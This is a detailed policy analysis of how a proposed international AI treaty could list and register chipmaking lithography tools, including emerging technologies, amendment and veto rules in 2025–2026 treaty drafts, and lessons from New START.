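Directed self-assembly is harder to list because it may require no new machine. A chipmaker coats the wafer with a material whose molecules each consist of two different polymers joined together. When heated, the two kinds of polymer separate into fine, regular lines or dots, and a coarser pattern already on the wafer guides where they form. An ordinary scanner can print the guiding pattern, and the coating and heating equipment is much like what every chip factory uses.

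If self-assembly forms four lines for each one in the guide, a 43 nm pattern from an immersion scanner becomes one of about 11 nm, much as it would with four-step patterning. None of the sample entries covers the material or the process. Listing the polymers would turn a registry of machines into one of chemicals, which are used in small quantities that are easy to hide. It would be more practical to watch how self-assembly affects what older scanners can make. If it ever let dry DUV machines make AI chips in quantity, the parties would need to extend the registry to those machines. A treaty could require general declarations from large fabs, which would give some warning.

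An electron-beam writer draws the pattern directly on the coating, without a mask. It can draw very fine lines, but a single beam covers the wafer slowly, so engineers are trying to run many beams side by side. One Russian project has built and tested a multi-cathode electron source for this purpose, but not a complete lithography machine, according to TechRadar's *Russia's new lithograph could arrive already behind the rest of the world*. The developers say it could cut exposure time from two weeks to five minutes per wafer, and they have about three years to deliver a prototype. At five minutes per wafer, each machine would expose 12 wafers an hour, so it would take 11 machines to match one high-NA scanner at its present speed.

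The threshold entry does not cover electron beams because they are not light. A functional entry would be awkward to apply because the same electron-beam writers serve many fields. AZoNano's *Vistec Showcases Momentum in E-Beam Lithography for Photonics and Advanced Semiconductor Applications* (2026) reports that the German manufacturer promotes its tools for both uses. University laboratories use electron-beam writers too. A minimum output would separate research tools from production tools without a dispute over their purpose. A limit of one wafer an hour would leave a wide margin on both sides, since one machine takes two weeks per wafer and another takes five minutes.

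### X-ray sources and helium atoms

The American start-up Substrate uses a particle accelerator to generate X-rays that print patterns on wafers. Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm class chipmaking with particle accelerators* reports that the company aims to make 2 nm-class chips and reach finer resolutions before 2030. ioplus' *Substrate emerges from stealth to take on ASML and TSMC* reports that it printed small features repeatedly in early 2024 and has since given demonstrations at American national laboratories.

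heise's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC* notes that Substrate, a start-up developing X-ray lithography, has published two microscope images but no X-ray wavelength or firm timetable. The images show that a machine can print a fine pattern, but they don't show its defect rate, speed or alignment over thousands of wafers. Bloomberg Government's *Thiel-Backed Chip Startup Is Seeking to Crack ASML Dominance* (2025) says the company is unlikely to succeed. At least one other start-up, Inversion Semiconductor, is working on X-ray lithography, according to Li's *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography* (2026).

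The threshold entry would cover Substrate's machine whatever its exact wavelength, because all X-rays have wavelengths far shorter than 193 nm. An entry for "EUV scanners", defined by their 13.5 nm light, would not cover it. This is a good reason to set an upper limit on wavelength instead of naming the wavelength in use today.

xLight, another American start-up, is developing a light source and not a whole lithography machine. It plans to use a free-electron laser, in which magnets make a beam of fast electrons give off light, to produce EUV light for scanners. The company was raising $350 million in June 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*. A scanner connected to this source would still be an EUV scanner, so the treaty would need no new tool class. But one source could in principle feed several scanners, and a brighter one could increase the output of a machine that the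 registry already contains. The registry should therefore record each scanner's light source and require owners to report a replacement.

Lace Lithography, a Norwegian company, wants to replace light with a beam of helium atoms, which change the coating where they land. It has raised $40 million, employs more than 50 people, and presented results at a lithography conference in early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Norwegian start up raises 40 million for helium atom beam lithography* (2026). The company says the method could eventually reach atomic resolution.

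The threshold entry refers to light, so it does not clearly cover Lace's machine, which uses helium atoms. A lawyer could argue that it does, because in quantum mechanics a moving atom has a wavelength, and helium's is much shorter than that of EUV light. An entry for electron or ion beams would not cover the machine, because the helium atoms carry no charge. The functional entry would cover it once it was more than a laboratory experiment, since the machine's stated purpose is to make advanced chips.

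### Coverage under the sample entries

| Tool | Status in December 2026 | Threshold entry | Functional entry | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-NA EUV | 10 running in September, production starting | Yes | Yes | None |
| Hyper-NA EUV | Under discussion | Yes | Yes | None |
| Chinese DUV immersion scanner | First few in production, under test | Probably, but NA unpublished | Disputed | List all scanners that print through a liquid |
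| Chinese EUV scanner | Prototype | Yes | Yes | A rule for prototypes |
| Canon dry DUV scanner | Orders opening | No | Probably not | None for now |
| Nanoimprint | In limited use, logic exploratory | No | Depends on the machine | A line based on feature size |
| Directed self-assembly | A materials process | No | No | Fab declarations, or wider scanner coverage |
| Multi-beam electron writer | Russian source tested, no full machine | No | Disputed | A line based on feature size and output |
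| Accelerator-based X-ray | Demonstrations | Yes | Yes | None |
| Free-electron-laser EUV source | In development | Only the scanner it feeds | Disputed | Record the source and any upgrade |
| Helium atom beam | Laboratory results | No | Yes, once past the laboratory | A line that does not depend on light |

One additional line could close most of the gaps in the threshold entry. It might read "any other equipment that can print features of 45 nm or finer in one step, on at least one wafer an hour". This would cover nanoimprint, fast electron-beam writers and atom beams without naming them. Unlike the functional entry, it would not depend on what the maker or owner says a machine is for.

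Under this wording, inspectors would have to measure feature size and speed, because no common formula exists to calculate them. The results would vary with the coating and the test pattern, so the annex would need a standard test. The wording would also cover the imprint machines that make augmented-reality lenses. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a registry, which restricts nobody's use of a machine.

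### When to list a new tool

If the list is worded broadly, the treaty still has to define when a machine is finished. It has to specify whether the duty to declare starts with the first laboratory print, the first delivery to a customer or the first volume production of chips. For the original EUV scanners, these points were many years apart. ASML built a working prototype in 2001, then shipped demonstration machines to two research centres in 2006 and a pre-production scanner to a chipmaker in 2010. It told Reuters that the first commercially available chips followed in 2019.

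| Technology | First prototype or print | First delivery | First volume production of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original EUV | 2001 | 2006 to research centres, 2010 to a chipmaker | 2019 |
| High-NA EUV | Print in April 2024 | December 2023 | Starting in 2026 |
| Chinese DUV immersion scanner | Prototype testing in 2025 | Due in 2026 | Not yet |

If states had listed EUV at the prototype stage, they would have filed reports for 18 years before anyone sold a chip made with it. Listing it at the first delivery to a chipmaker would have cut this to nine years. Such a long wait is not typical of later machines. ASML shipped the first High-NA EUV machine to Intel, in parts, in December 2023, but did not print the first patterns with the technology until the following April, at its own laboratory. The Chinese scanner may go from prototype tests to delivery in about a year.

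Many prototypes never lead to production tools, which weakens the case for listing tools early, even when development moves this fast. X-ray lithography is a good example. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reports that researchers were using X-rays to print lines a thousandth of a millimetre wide in the early 1960s, and that IBM demonstrated a method very similar to Substrate's in the early 1990s. Chipmakers never adopted X-ray lithography for mainstream production. A treaty that listed it when those first lines were printed would have collected decades of declarations from university and company laboratories, but none for production machines.

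Announcements are an especially poor trigger for work on a new entry. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that China had caused a stir a few years earlier by claiming to have a 193 nm scanner, but that he had yet to hear of its use in mass production. Ahn thinks the recent EUV claims may be partly an attempt to persuade the United States and its allies to relax their export controls. Another South Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, pointed to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results. If governments started work on a new entry after each announcement, they could spend much of their time arguing about the claims.

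A duty to declare prototypes would burden open research most and reveal least about the secret projects that worry other governments. In the Shenzhen project, engineers worked under false names, and Reuters did not report the machine until months after its completion. A state that hides a project this carefully would be unlikely to declare it because an annex required it, and inspectors would have little chance of finding one machine in one laboratory.

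If a tool is listed late, some machines will be missing from the registry when they start to matter. If high-NA EUV became declarable only once chipmakers used it for volume production, inspectors would first have to trace the 13 or so machines already delivered or on their way. If Aishengna keeps to its plan, it will have built about 25 scanners by the end of 2027, perhaps before any of them makes chips in volume. Outsiders may also be unable to tell when volume production begins. The Chinese article on nanoimprint describes Samsung's early use of the method as internal validation, then cites a consultancy that says Samsung used it to mass-produce memory in 2020.

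The phrase "mass production" also causes confusion. Reports on Aishengna use it for a run of about five scanners, which means producing the tool, not chips. JP Morgan analysts made the same distinction in July, writing that a handful of immersion tools did not amount to tools fit for high-volume manufacturing, where yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers matter.

Forecasts are too uncertain to set the date of a list entry in advance. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put commercial-scale Chinese immersion lithography in the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). News of the first production run came a month later. The forecast may still prove right, because five machines that need more testing are not a commercial-scale industry. But postponing a treaty entry until 2034 because of this forecast would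 leave out every machine built before then.

Delivery is the best of the three points at which the duty could begin, but it would miss a company that uses its own machine. Substrate wants to compete with TSMC as well as ASML, so it may print chips itself and sell no tools. Huawei is testing the Yuliangsheng scanner on its own production lines. The duty should therefore begin when a machine is installed at any site that makes chips for use or sale, whoever owns the machine, or when a laboratory machine first prints chips that leave the site.

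For earlier stages, a much lighter duty would be enough. Once a new kind of machine had printed a complete wafer, the state could send the inspectorate a short notice giving the printing method and location, but no performance figures. The handful of start-ups described here suggests that such projects are few, so there would be little paperwork. Secret projects would still go unreported, but the other notices would give the experts time to draft a definition and a test before the first machine reached a factory.

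### When to delete an entry

Age alone is a bad reason to delete a tool class. In October 2026 the Dutch company Xiver bought an ASML PAS 5500, a DUV machine from a range that dates from the early 1990s, to make photonic and other specialised devices, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Xiver adds to manufacturing capabilities*. Xiver's chief technology officer said the tool let the firm make structures it could not make before. Such a machine could safely stay off an AI registry because of what it can make, even though it is still useful.

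The main test for deleting a class of tools from the list should be whether it can still help make significant numbers of AI chips, including through multi-patterning and self-assembly. Experts would have to repeat the calculation that excludes Canon's dry scanner, using the best overlay that an upgrade could provide. Deletion would also be premature if the computing power needed for dangerous AI were falling at the time.

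A class of tool should stay on the list while its lenses, stages or light sources could help someone build a more advanced scanner. Reuters reported that the Shenzhen team salvaged components from older ASML machines, and that auctions in China were still selling old ASML lithography equipment in October 2025. An owner who scraps a registered machine should therefore have to account for its optics before the inspectorate closes the file.

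Entries for technologies that fail could lapse automatically, but only after a long time. If an entry for EUV had begun with the 2001 prototype and lapsed after five years without a delivery to a chipmaker, it would have ended in 2006, four years before the first delivery. A ten-year limit would have been just long enough. A method can also return after its entry has lapsed, as X-ray lithography did three decades after IBM's demonstration. The inspectorate should therefore keep the old definition and its last count of the machines, so that it can restore the entry without starting again.

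## AI treaty drafts of 2025 and 2026, and a test of the amendment rules on one new scanner

One of the most detailed AI treaty drafts, published by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025, leaves its list of chipmaking equipment to an annex that nobody has written. The draft does give the United States and China each a veto over changes to such a list, so either could keep its own new scanner off it indefinitely.

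### The institute's draft

Article II of the draft by Scher and colleagues defines "AI chip manufacturing equipment" as equipment for making, testing, assembling or packaging AI chips. It mentions lithography, and a bracketed note leaves a fuller list to the annex. The definition leaves unclear whether a machine has to appear on that list to be covered. If a Chinese company built a new kind of scanner for AI chips, the United States could argue that the general wording already covered it, and China could answer that the annex did not mention it. A sentence stating that the annex only gives examples, as the nuclear suppliers' Trigger List does, would remove the doubt.

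Under Article III, an Executive Council governs the agreement, and its first members are the United States and China. A technical body under a Director-General coordinates inspections and proposes changes to technical definitions. Either council member can veto these changes, and so can any member admitted later. Other governments can join the council's discussions by invitation but cannot vote. The Netherlands and Japan, where the established scanner makers are based, would therefore have no vote at first on which scanners the annex listed.

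The draft sets no deadline for a veto. It is also unclear on whether a change applies while the council is considering it or only once both governments have agreed.

When waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can act alone, but only to change the computing thresholds for AI training, the size of the chip clusters that states must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This emergency power does not cover equipment. The omission may be deliberate, since a better training method can spread in days while a new scanner takes years to affect the supply of chips. But it means a machine can be added only through the ordinary procedure, which allows vetoes and has no deadline.

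Under Article VI, the technical body monitors factories that make AI chips, along with "key inputs" to production. The commentary suggests EUV machines as one of the first inputs to monitor. Production must stop at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor. But the article contains no register of scanners. The draft's only detailed register, in Article V, is for chip clusters. States submit it within 120 days, with locations and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days.

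For equipment, the draft relies mainly on control of sales. The whole council must agree to any sale of chipmaking equipment between parties or within one of them. If the annex listed a Chinese scanner, the United States could block its sale to a factory in Shanghai. China could likewise block ASML from selling a scanner to Intel. A state that withdraws from the agreement must also hand over or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment during a 12-month notice period. A new entry in this annex would therefore place heavy restrictions on the scanner's home country, which gives that country a strong reason to use its veto.

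Changes to the main text also need only the council's consensus. Scher and colleagues argue that this rule makes the agreement hard to weaken under short-term pressure. Their argument is sound for a fixed limit on AI training but weak for a list of machines. As new tools replace old ones, an unchanged list covers a smaller share of the machines that matter, so vetoing an update can weaken the agreement without anyone voting to relax it.

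### Other drafts

A second text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It shares much of its wording with the institute's draft but gives the two powers less control. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. If the council cannot agree on a technical change within 24 hours, it decides by a simple majority of those present and voting. The quorum is two-thirds, or ten members, so six votes could be enough to adopt a change over the objections of China, Russia and the United States. Those governments would probably not accept this for their chip industries.

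The book's draft has two overlapping routes for updating an equipment list. The council can change technical definitions, but a conference of all parties, which meets at least once a year, revises the annexes on the council's recommendation. A list of machines in an annex is both a technical definition and part of an annex, so a new entry might take a day through the council or a year through the conference. The emergency power is the same as in the institute's draft and does not cover equipment either.

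The notes to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* text mention the alternative of using different procedures for different definitions, depending on how much a definition matters and how quickly technology might force a change. The notes do not develop the idea, but it suits a tool list better than a single procedure for all definitions.

Some other proposals would leave equipment lists to exporting governments or concentrate on AI developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which members would withhold the most advanced AI chips from states that did not comply with international safeguards. It treats EUV machines and advanced optics as chokepoints for export controls, which would probably keep tightening. Exporting governments can revise such controls quickly, but they learn little from them about scanners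 that a rival builds for itself. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check. An agreement limited to development and deployment would not need a list of scanners.

### New START and "new kinds" of weapons

The closest precedent for a list that two rivals must agree on is New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The two presidents signed it in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

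New START covered intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, an American commentary prepared for the Senate, distinguishes a "new type" of weapon from a "new kind". A new missile that met one of the treaty's definitions was a new type, and the limits applied to it automatically. A new kind was a strategic offensive weapon that met none of those definitions. In lithography, a Chinese EUV scanner would be a new type under an entry for EUV scanners, and a machine that prints with helium atoms would be a new kind.

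If one side thought the other was developing a new kind of weapon, Article V let it raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body. According to the commentary, this clause only added emphasis, because either side could already put any concern on the agenda. The side with the new weapon had to try to resolve the dispute but did not have to delay deploying it.

Russia's new weapons soon tested these rules. Melamed and Rusten (2019), in *Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems*, considered six of them for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. One was Avangard, a missile-launched glider that manoeuvres at very high speed. The treaty didn't define gliders, but its limits applied to Avangard because Russia planned to put it on ICBMs. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, met none of the treaty's definitions, so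 the limits could apply to them only if both governments agreed.

Russia accepted that Avangard counted under the treaty and showed it to American officials from 24 to 26 November 2019 (Dahlgren, *Russia Shows Avangard Hypersonic Weapon to United States*). The Russian defence ministry said the aim was to keep the treaty viable, though the treaty may also have required the exhibition. *Russia shows Avangard system* (2019), a post on the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces blog, first described the event as largely a goodwill gesture. An update noted that the treaty required an exhibition if Russia had declared a new variant of an existing missile.

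The exhibition did not settle how to count Avangard's warheads. Inspectors were supposed to count the warheads on a missile, but the host could cover them first, and the procedure was designed for cone-shaped objects of a certain size. Avangard was one large object, so an inspector could not tell whether the cover hid the glider or several ordinary warheads. The original START treaty of 1991 had avoided this problem by counting every missile of that type as carrying six warheads, however many it held.

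A lithography treaty could run into the same trouble even when its list is up to date. If inspectors measured resolution with a standard test mask, for example, they could not use that test on a machine that prints without a mask. A new entry may therefore need a new inspection procedure. In 1989, the two sides did add a radiation test for counting warheads to an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which was already in force.

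The two governments did not resolve the question of Poseidon and Burevestnik. Russia was willing to discuss them but argued that covering them would require an amendment and a new ratification. The United States raised Russia's new weapons in the commission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Moscow Expresses Frustration About U.S. Stance on New START*. American officials also made including all the new weapons one of their conditions for extending the treaty, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Inspection of New Russian Missile May Revive Stalled Arms Control Talks* (2019). The treaty could run for ten years plus an extension of up to five. It expired on 5 February 2026 (encyclopedia article *New START*), with no published agreement covering either weapon.

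The right to raise a question had some value because it gave each side a place to complain, but it gave neither side a way to get a decision. Avangard came under the limits because it was mounted on a missile that the treaty already covered.

### One new scanner under each rule

To compare the rules, suppose a treaty's annex lists DUV immersion scanners and EUV scanners, and defines EUV scanners by their 13.5 nm light. On day 0, country A unveils an X-ray scanner that one of its companies has built. X-rays have a much shorter wavelength, so neither entry covers the machine. Country B proposes a new entry for it the same day.

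The table shows when the new entry would bind country A if the treaty borrowed each rule. The calculations are analysis, and they depend on these assumptions:

- Each body uses all the time that its rule allows, and sending notices takes no time.
- An annual meeting can fall anywhere from 0 to 365 days after it becomes possible to decide.
- Under the chemical weapons rule, country A objects on the last possible day.
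- The safeguards rule has no time limit for expert work, so the table allows 180 days for the experts and the Board together.
- The suppliers' and Wassenaar rules depend on national law, so the table adds the fastest American implementation described in earlier sections, 14 months and 5 months.
- The majority vote follows the Montreal Protocol's rule for adjustments, extended to new tool classes, with the 242 days that most of the 1995 adjustments took to enter into force.

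| Rule | Calculation in days | Entry binds on day | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, no objection | 90 + 90 + 180 | 360 | Nobody tries |
| Chemical weapons, with objection | 180 + (0 to 365) + 180 | 360 to 725 | More than a third of those voting |
| Nuclear safeguards | 180 + 122 | About 300 | Probably any one state, among the experts |
| Nuclear suppliers | (0 to 365) + 426 | 426 to 791 | Any member |
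| Wassenaar | (0 to 365) + 152 | 152 to 517 | Any member |
| Binding majority vote | (183 to 548) + 242 | 425 to 790 | More than a third of those voting, or half of either protected group |
| Institute's draft, ordinary change | No time limits | Unknown | The United States or China |
| Institute's draft, emergency power | Does not apply to equipment | Never | Not applicable |
| Emergency power, if extended to equipment | 0, then lapses after 30 | 0 | The United States or China, from day 30 |

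The Wassenaar rule can be the fastest of the established procedures, but only if country A agrees to list its own machine. The safeguards rule also looks quick, but the Board has never used it to amend the annexes. The chemical weapons rule is the only one that has been used to overcome a formal objection in a security treaty. The novichok amendment took 600 days, well inside the calculated range.

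The majority vote is slow. If country B misses the Montreal rule's six-month deadline for proposals by a day, its proposal is delayed by a year. A treaty could avoid most of this delay by letting members vote in writing or call a special session.

The table leaves out two delays. The first comes before day 0, because somebody has to notice the machine and make a formal proposal. The novichok process started 195 days after the first question, and a similar delay would extend the unopposed chemical weapons procedure from 360 days to 555. The second delay comes afterwards, in domestic law. Canada took about eight months after the novichok amendment. If country A took as long, its companies would have no duty to report until about day 600, even without the first delay.

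Meanwhile, country A could keep building scanners. If it built 20 a year, the rate that the Chinese maker Aishengna reportedly plans for 2027, it would have finished about 20 by day 360 and about 43 by day 790.

### Who is likely to have the veto

Under the institute's draft, if country A is Japan, the United States and China can list the scanner together without Japan's consent. But if country A is China or the United States, its own consent is required. Many of the new makers and start-ups are in those two countries.

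Either government could retaliate if the other vetoed a listing, because the draft requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve each medium-sized AI training run and both governments to consent to equipment sales. If China refused to list a scanner, the United States could hold up Chinese training runs or purchases from ASML until China changed its mind. This might produce a deal, but it might also turn a technical question about one machine into a dispute over the whole agreement, as happened when American officials tied New START's extension to Russia's new weapons.

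### Review dates, and experts who have to propose

Both drafts provide for a review conference every three years, and Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may have to be shorter. Three years is probably too long for lithography, because a new maker could appear and start production between two conferences. Aishengna reportedly went from its founding to its first production run in just under three years.

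More frequent reviews would help only if the experts had to propose entries and the members had to answer by a fixed date. In both drafts, the Director-General proposes changes "as necessary", which allows them to propose none. In the institute's draft, a Director-General also needs both governments' agreement to serve a second four-year term, and so has a reason to avoid proposals that one of them would resent.

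A treaty could set the trigger in advance, though neither draft does. Under such a rule, the experts would have 60 days to propose an entry once a machine had printed features of 45 nm or finer at a rate of at least one wafer an hour.

The main danger is that scanner makers could capture the expert panel. Most people who understand scanners well work for the companies that build them, or used to. They could choose an overlay limit that covered a competitor's machine but not their own. Including engineers from chipmakers would help balance the panel, because their employers buy from more than one supplier and gain little from favouring one. Experts should also have to publish their reasons. No panel would be fully independent with so few makers in the world, but a fixed physical test would leave fewer decisions to the panel.

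### Notice of unlisted machines, and trade secrets

Country B can propose an entry only if it knows about the scanner. In the hypothetical case country A unveils it, but a real government might keep it secret. New START required notice within five days of a new missile prototype's arrival at a declared facility, so the other side did not have to rely only on its own suspicions. But the blog post on Avangard describes uncertainty over whether Russia's Sarmat missile had reached the prototype stage, because the early tests may have used a model rather than a complete missile. For scanners, the first complete printed wafer would be a clearer event from which to start the notice period.

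Companies would object that such a notice gives away trade secrets, and under the institute's draft they would have good reason, because the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The United States, which uses overlay to set export controls, would see the overlay figures for a Chinese scanner, and China, which is trying to build a rival to ASML's machine, would see ASML's figures. New START's confidentiality rules would not solve this, because they restricted what each side could publish, not what it could learn about the other.

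The registry could work with much less information. The first notice could leave out performance figures, and inspectors who had to check performance could read the data at the factory without taking copies, much as the institute's draft forbids inspectors to remove data from AI training sites. The registry could also adapt the original START treaty's way of counting warheads, though no draft applies it to scanners, and treat every machine in a class as if it had the best performance possible for that class. Owners would then not have to reveal each scanner's overlay or report every upgrade, but the estimate of how many chips a country could make would be less accurate.

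### Provisional listing, and the fear of a rival's motives

With a small change to the text, the emergency power in both drafts could cover equipment, but 30 days would be too short. If states update a scanner registry every 90 days, as the institute's draft requires for chips, a 30-day listing has a one in three chance of including an update. Otherwise, it would lapse before anyone had to declare anything. A provisional listing of 180 days would include about two updates.

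Country A would suspect that country B wanted to hold back its industry. This suspicion would be reasonable under the institute's draft, because a listed machine cannot be transferred without both powers' consent, and six months without sales could ruin a young scanner company. The solution is to keep two lists, one of machines that states must declare and a shorter one of machines whose sale needs approval. A provisional entry would go only on the first list. Neither draft separates the two, so it is easy to see why a country would want a veto over new entries.

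A registry could also create a military risk by showing a rival where the scanners are. Article XII of the institute's draft allows attacks on facilities that directly enable the development of superintelligence, as a last resort and on credible evidence. Large chip factories are hard to hide, so most locations would be known anyway, but the registry would also show which factories had the best machines. No confidentiality rule can keep that from a rival government entitled to the data. States could reduce the risk by declaring exact positions only to visiting inspectors, but some risk would remain.

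### Adding, tightening and deleting

The Montreal Protocol makes it easier to tighten an existing control than to add a new chemical. For a registry, the difference between adding and deleting may matter more, because listing a machine by mistake creates some unnecessary reports, while deleting one by mistake leaves it untracked, and inspectors may have to search for it years later. A treaty could therefore let a two-thirds majority add or tighten an entry but require the agreement of all the main powers to remove or relax one. This would keep the protection against weakening that Scher and colleagues want from consensus, without letting one government block new or tighter controls.

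States would give up some of their right to consent to changes under such a rule, and some governments may refuse to join as a result. The rule would be easier to defend if the treaty's main text limited new entries to creating an obligation to declare, and capped how far each change could move a threshold. A party could also keep the right to opt out of a permanent entry, which would at least make its refusal public.

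Refusing to declare a tool should have a consequence. New START is a useful precedent, since the two sides exchanged missile test data for equal numbers of launches. If country A declined to declare its X-ray scanners, country B could withhold the same number of its own machines from the registry, so country A would know what it lost by refusing. The risk is that each side keeps withholding more, which may be tolerable for a few prototypes but not for hundreds of production machines.

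### Machines already installed

New START also specified exactly when a weapon began to count. A missile became subject to the treaty when it first left its factory, and a bomber when its airframe first left the building where it was assembled. Each side had 45 days after the treaty entered into force to hand over its initial data. For a scanner, the equivalent starting point would be its installation at a chip factory, even if that came before the new entry in the list.

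Owners could object that they bought their scanners under different rules. That would be a fair objection to a new restriction on use, but it is a weak reason to refuse a request for a serial number and an address. Tracing resold machines would take more work, so older tools might need a longer deadline, and the 120 days that the institute's draft allows for the first register of chips seems reasonable.

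### The same scanner under a combined rule

These options could work together. The timetable below is analysis, and the lengths of its periods are judgements that negotiators might well change.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Country A's X-ray scanner prints its first complete wafers and passes the agreed test |
| 5 | Country A notifies the inspectorate of the printing method and site |
| 65 | The expert body proposes an entry, which applies provisionally |
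| 95 | Country A declares its installed machines |
| 245 | The provisional entry ends, and members must have voted on a permanent one |

Country A would declare the scanner 265 days earlier than under the chemical weapons rule with no objections. At 20 machines a year, it would have built about five by the time it declared the scanner. Country A could not block the provisional entry, but it could refuse the permanent one, and country B could respond by doing the same.

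The timetable assumes that country A has already passed a law requiring companies to report provisional entries, since a new law for each machine would take longer than the whole procedure. It also assumes that country A sends an honest notice on day 5. If it kept the scanner secret, the inspectorate would have to learn of it from intelligence agencies, whistleblowers or a factory visit, and the 60-day period could not start until then.
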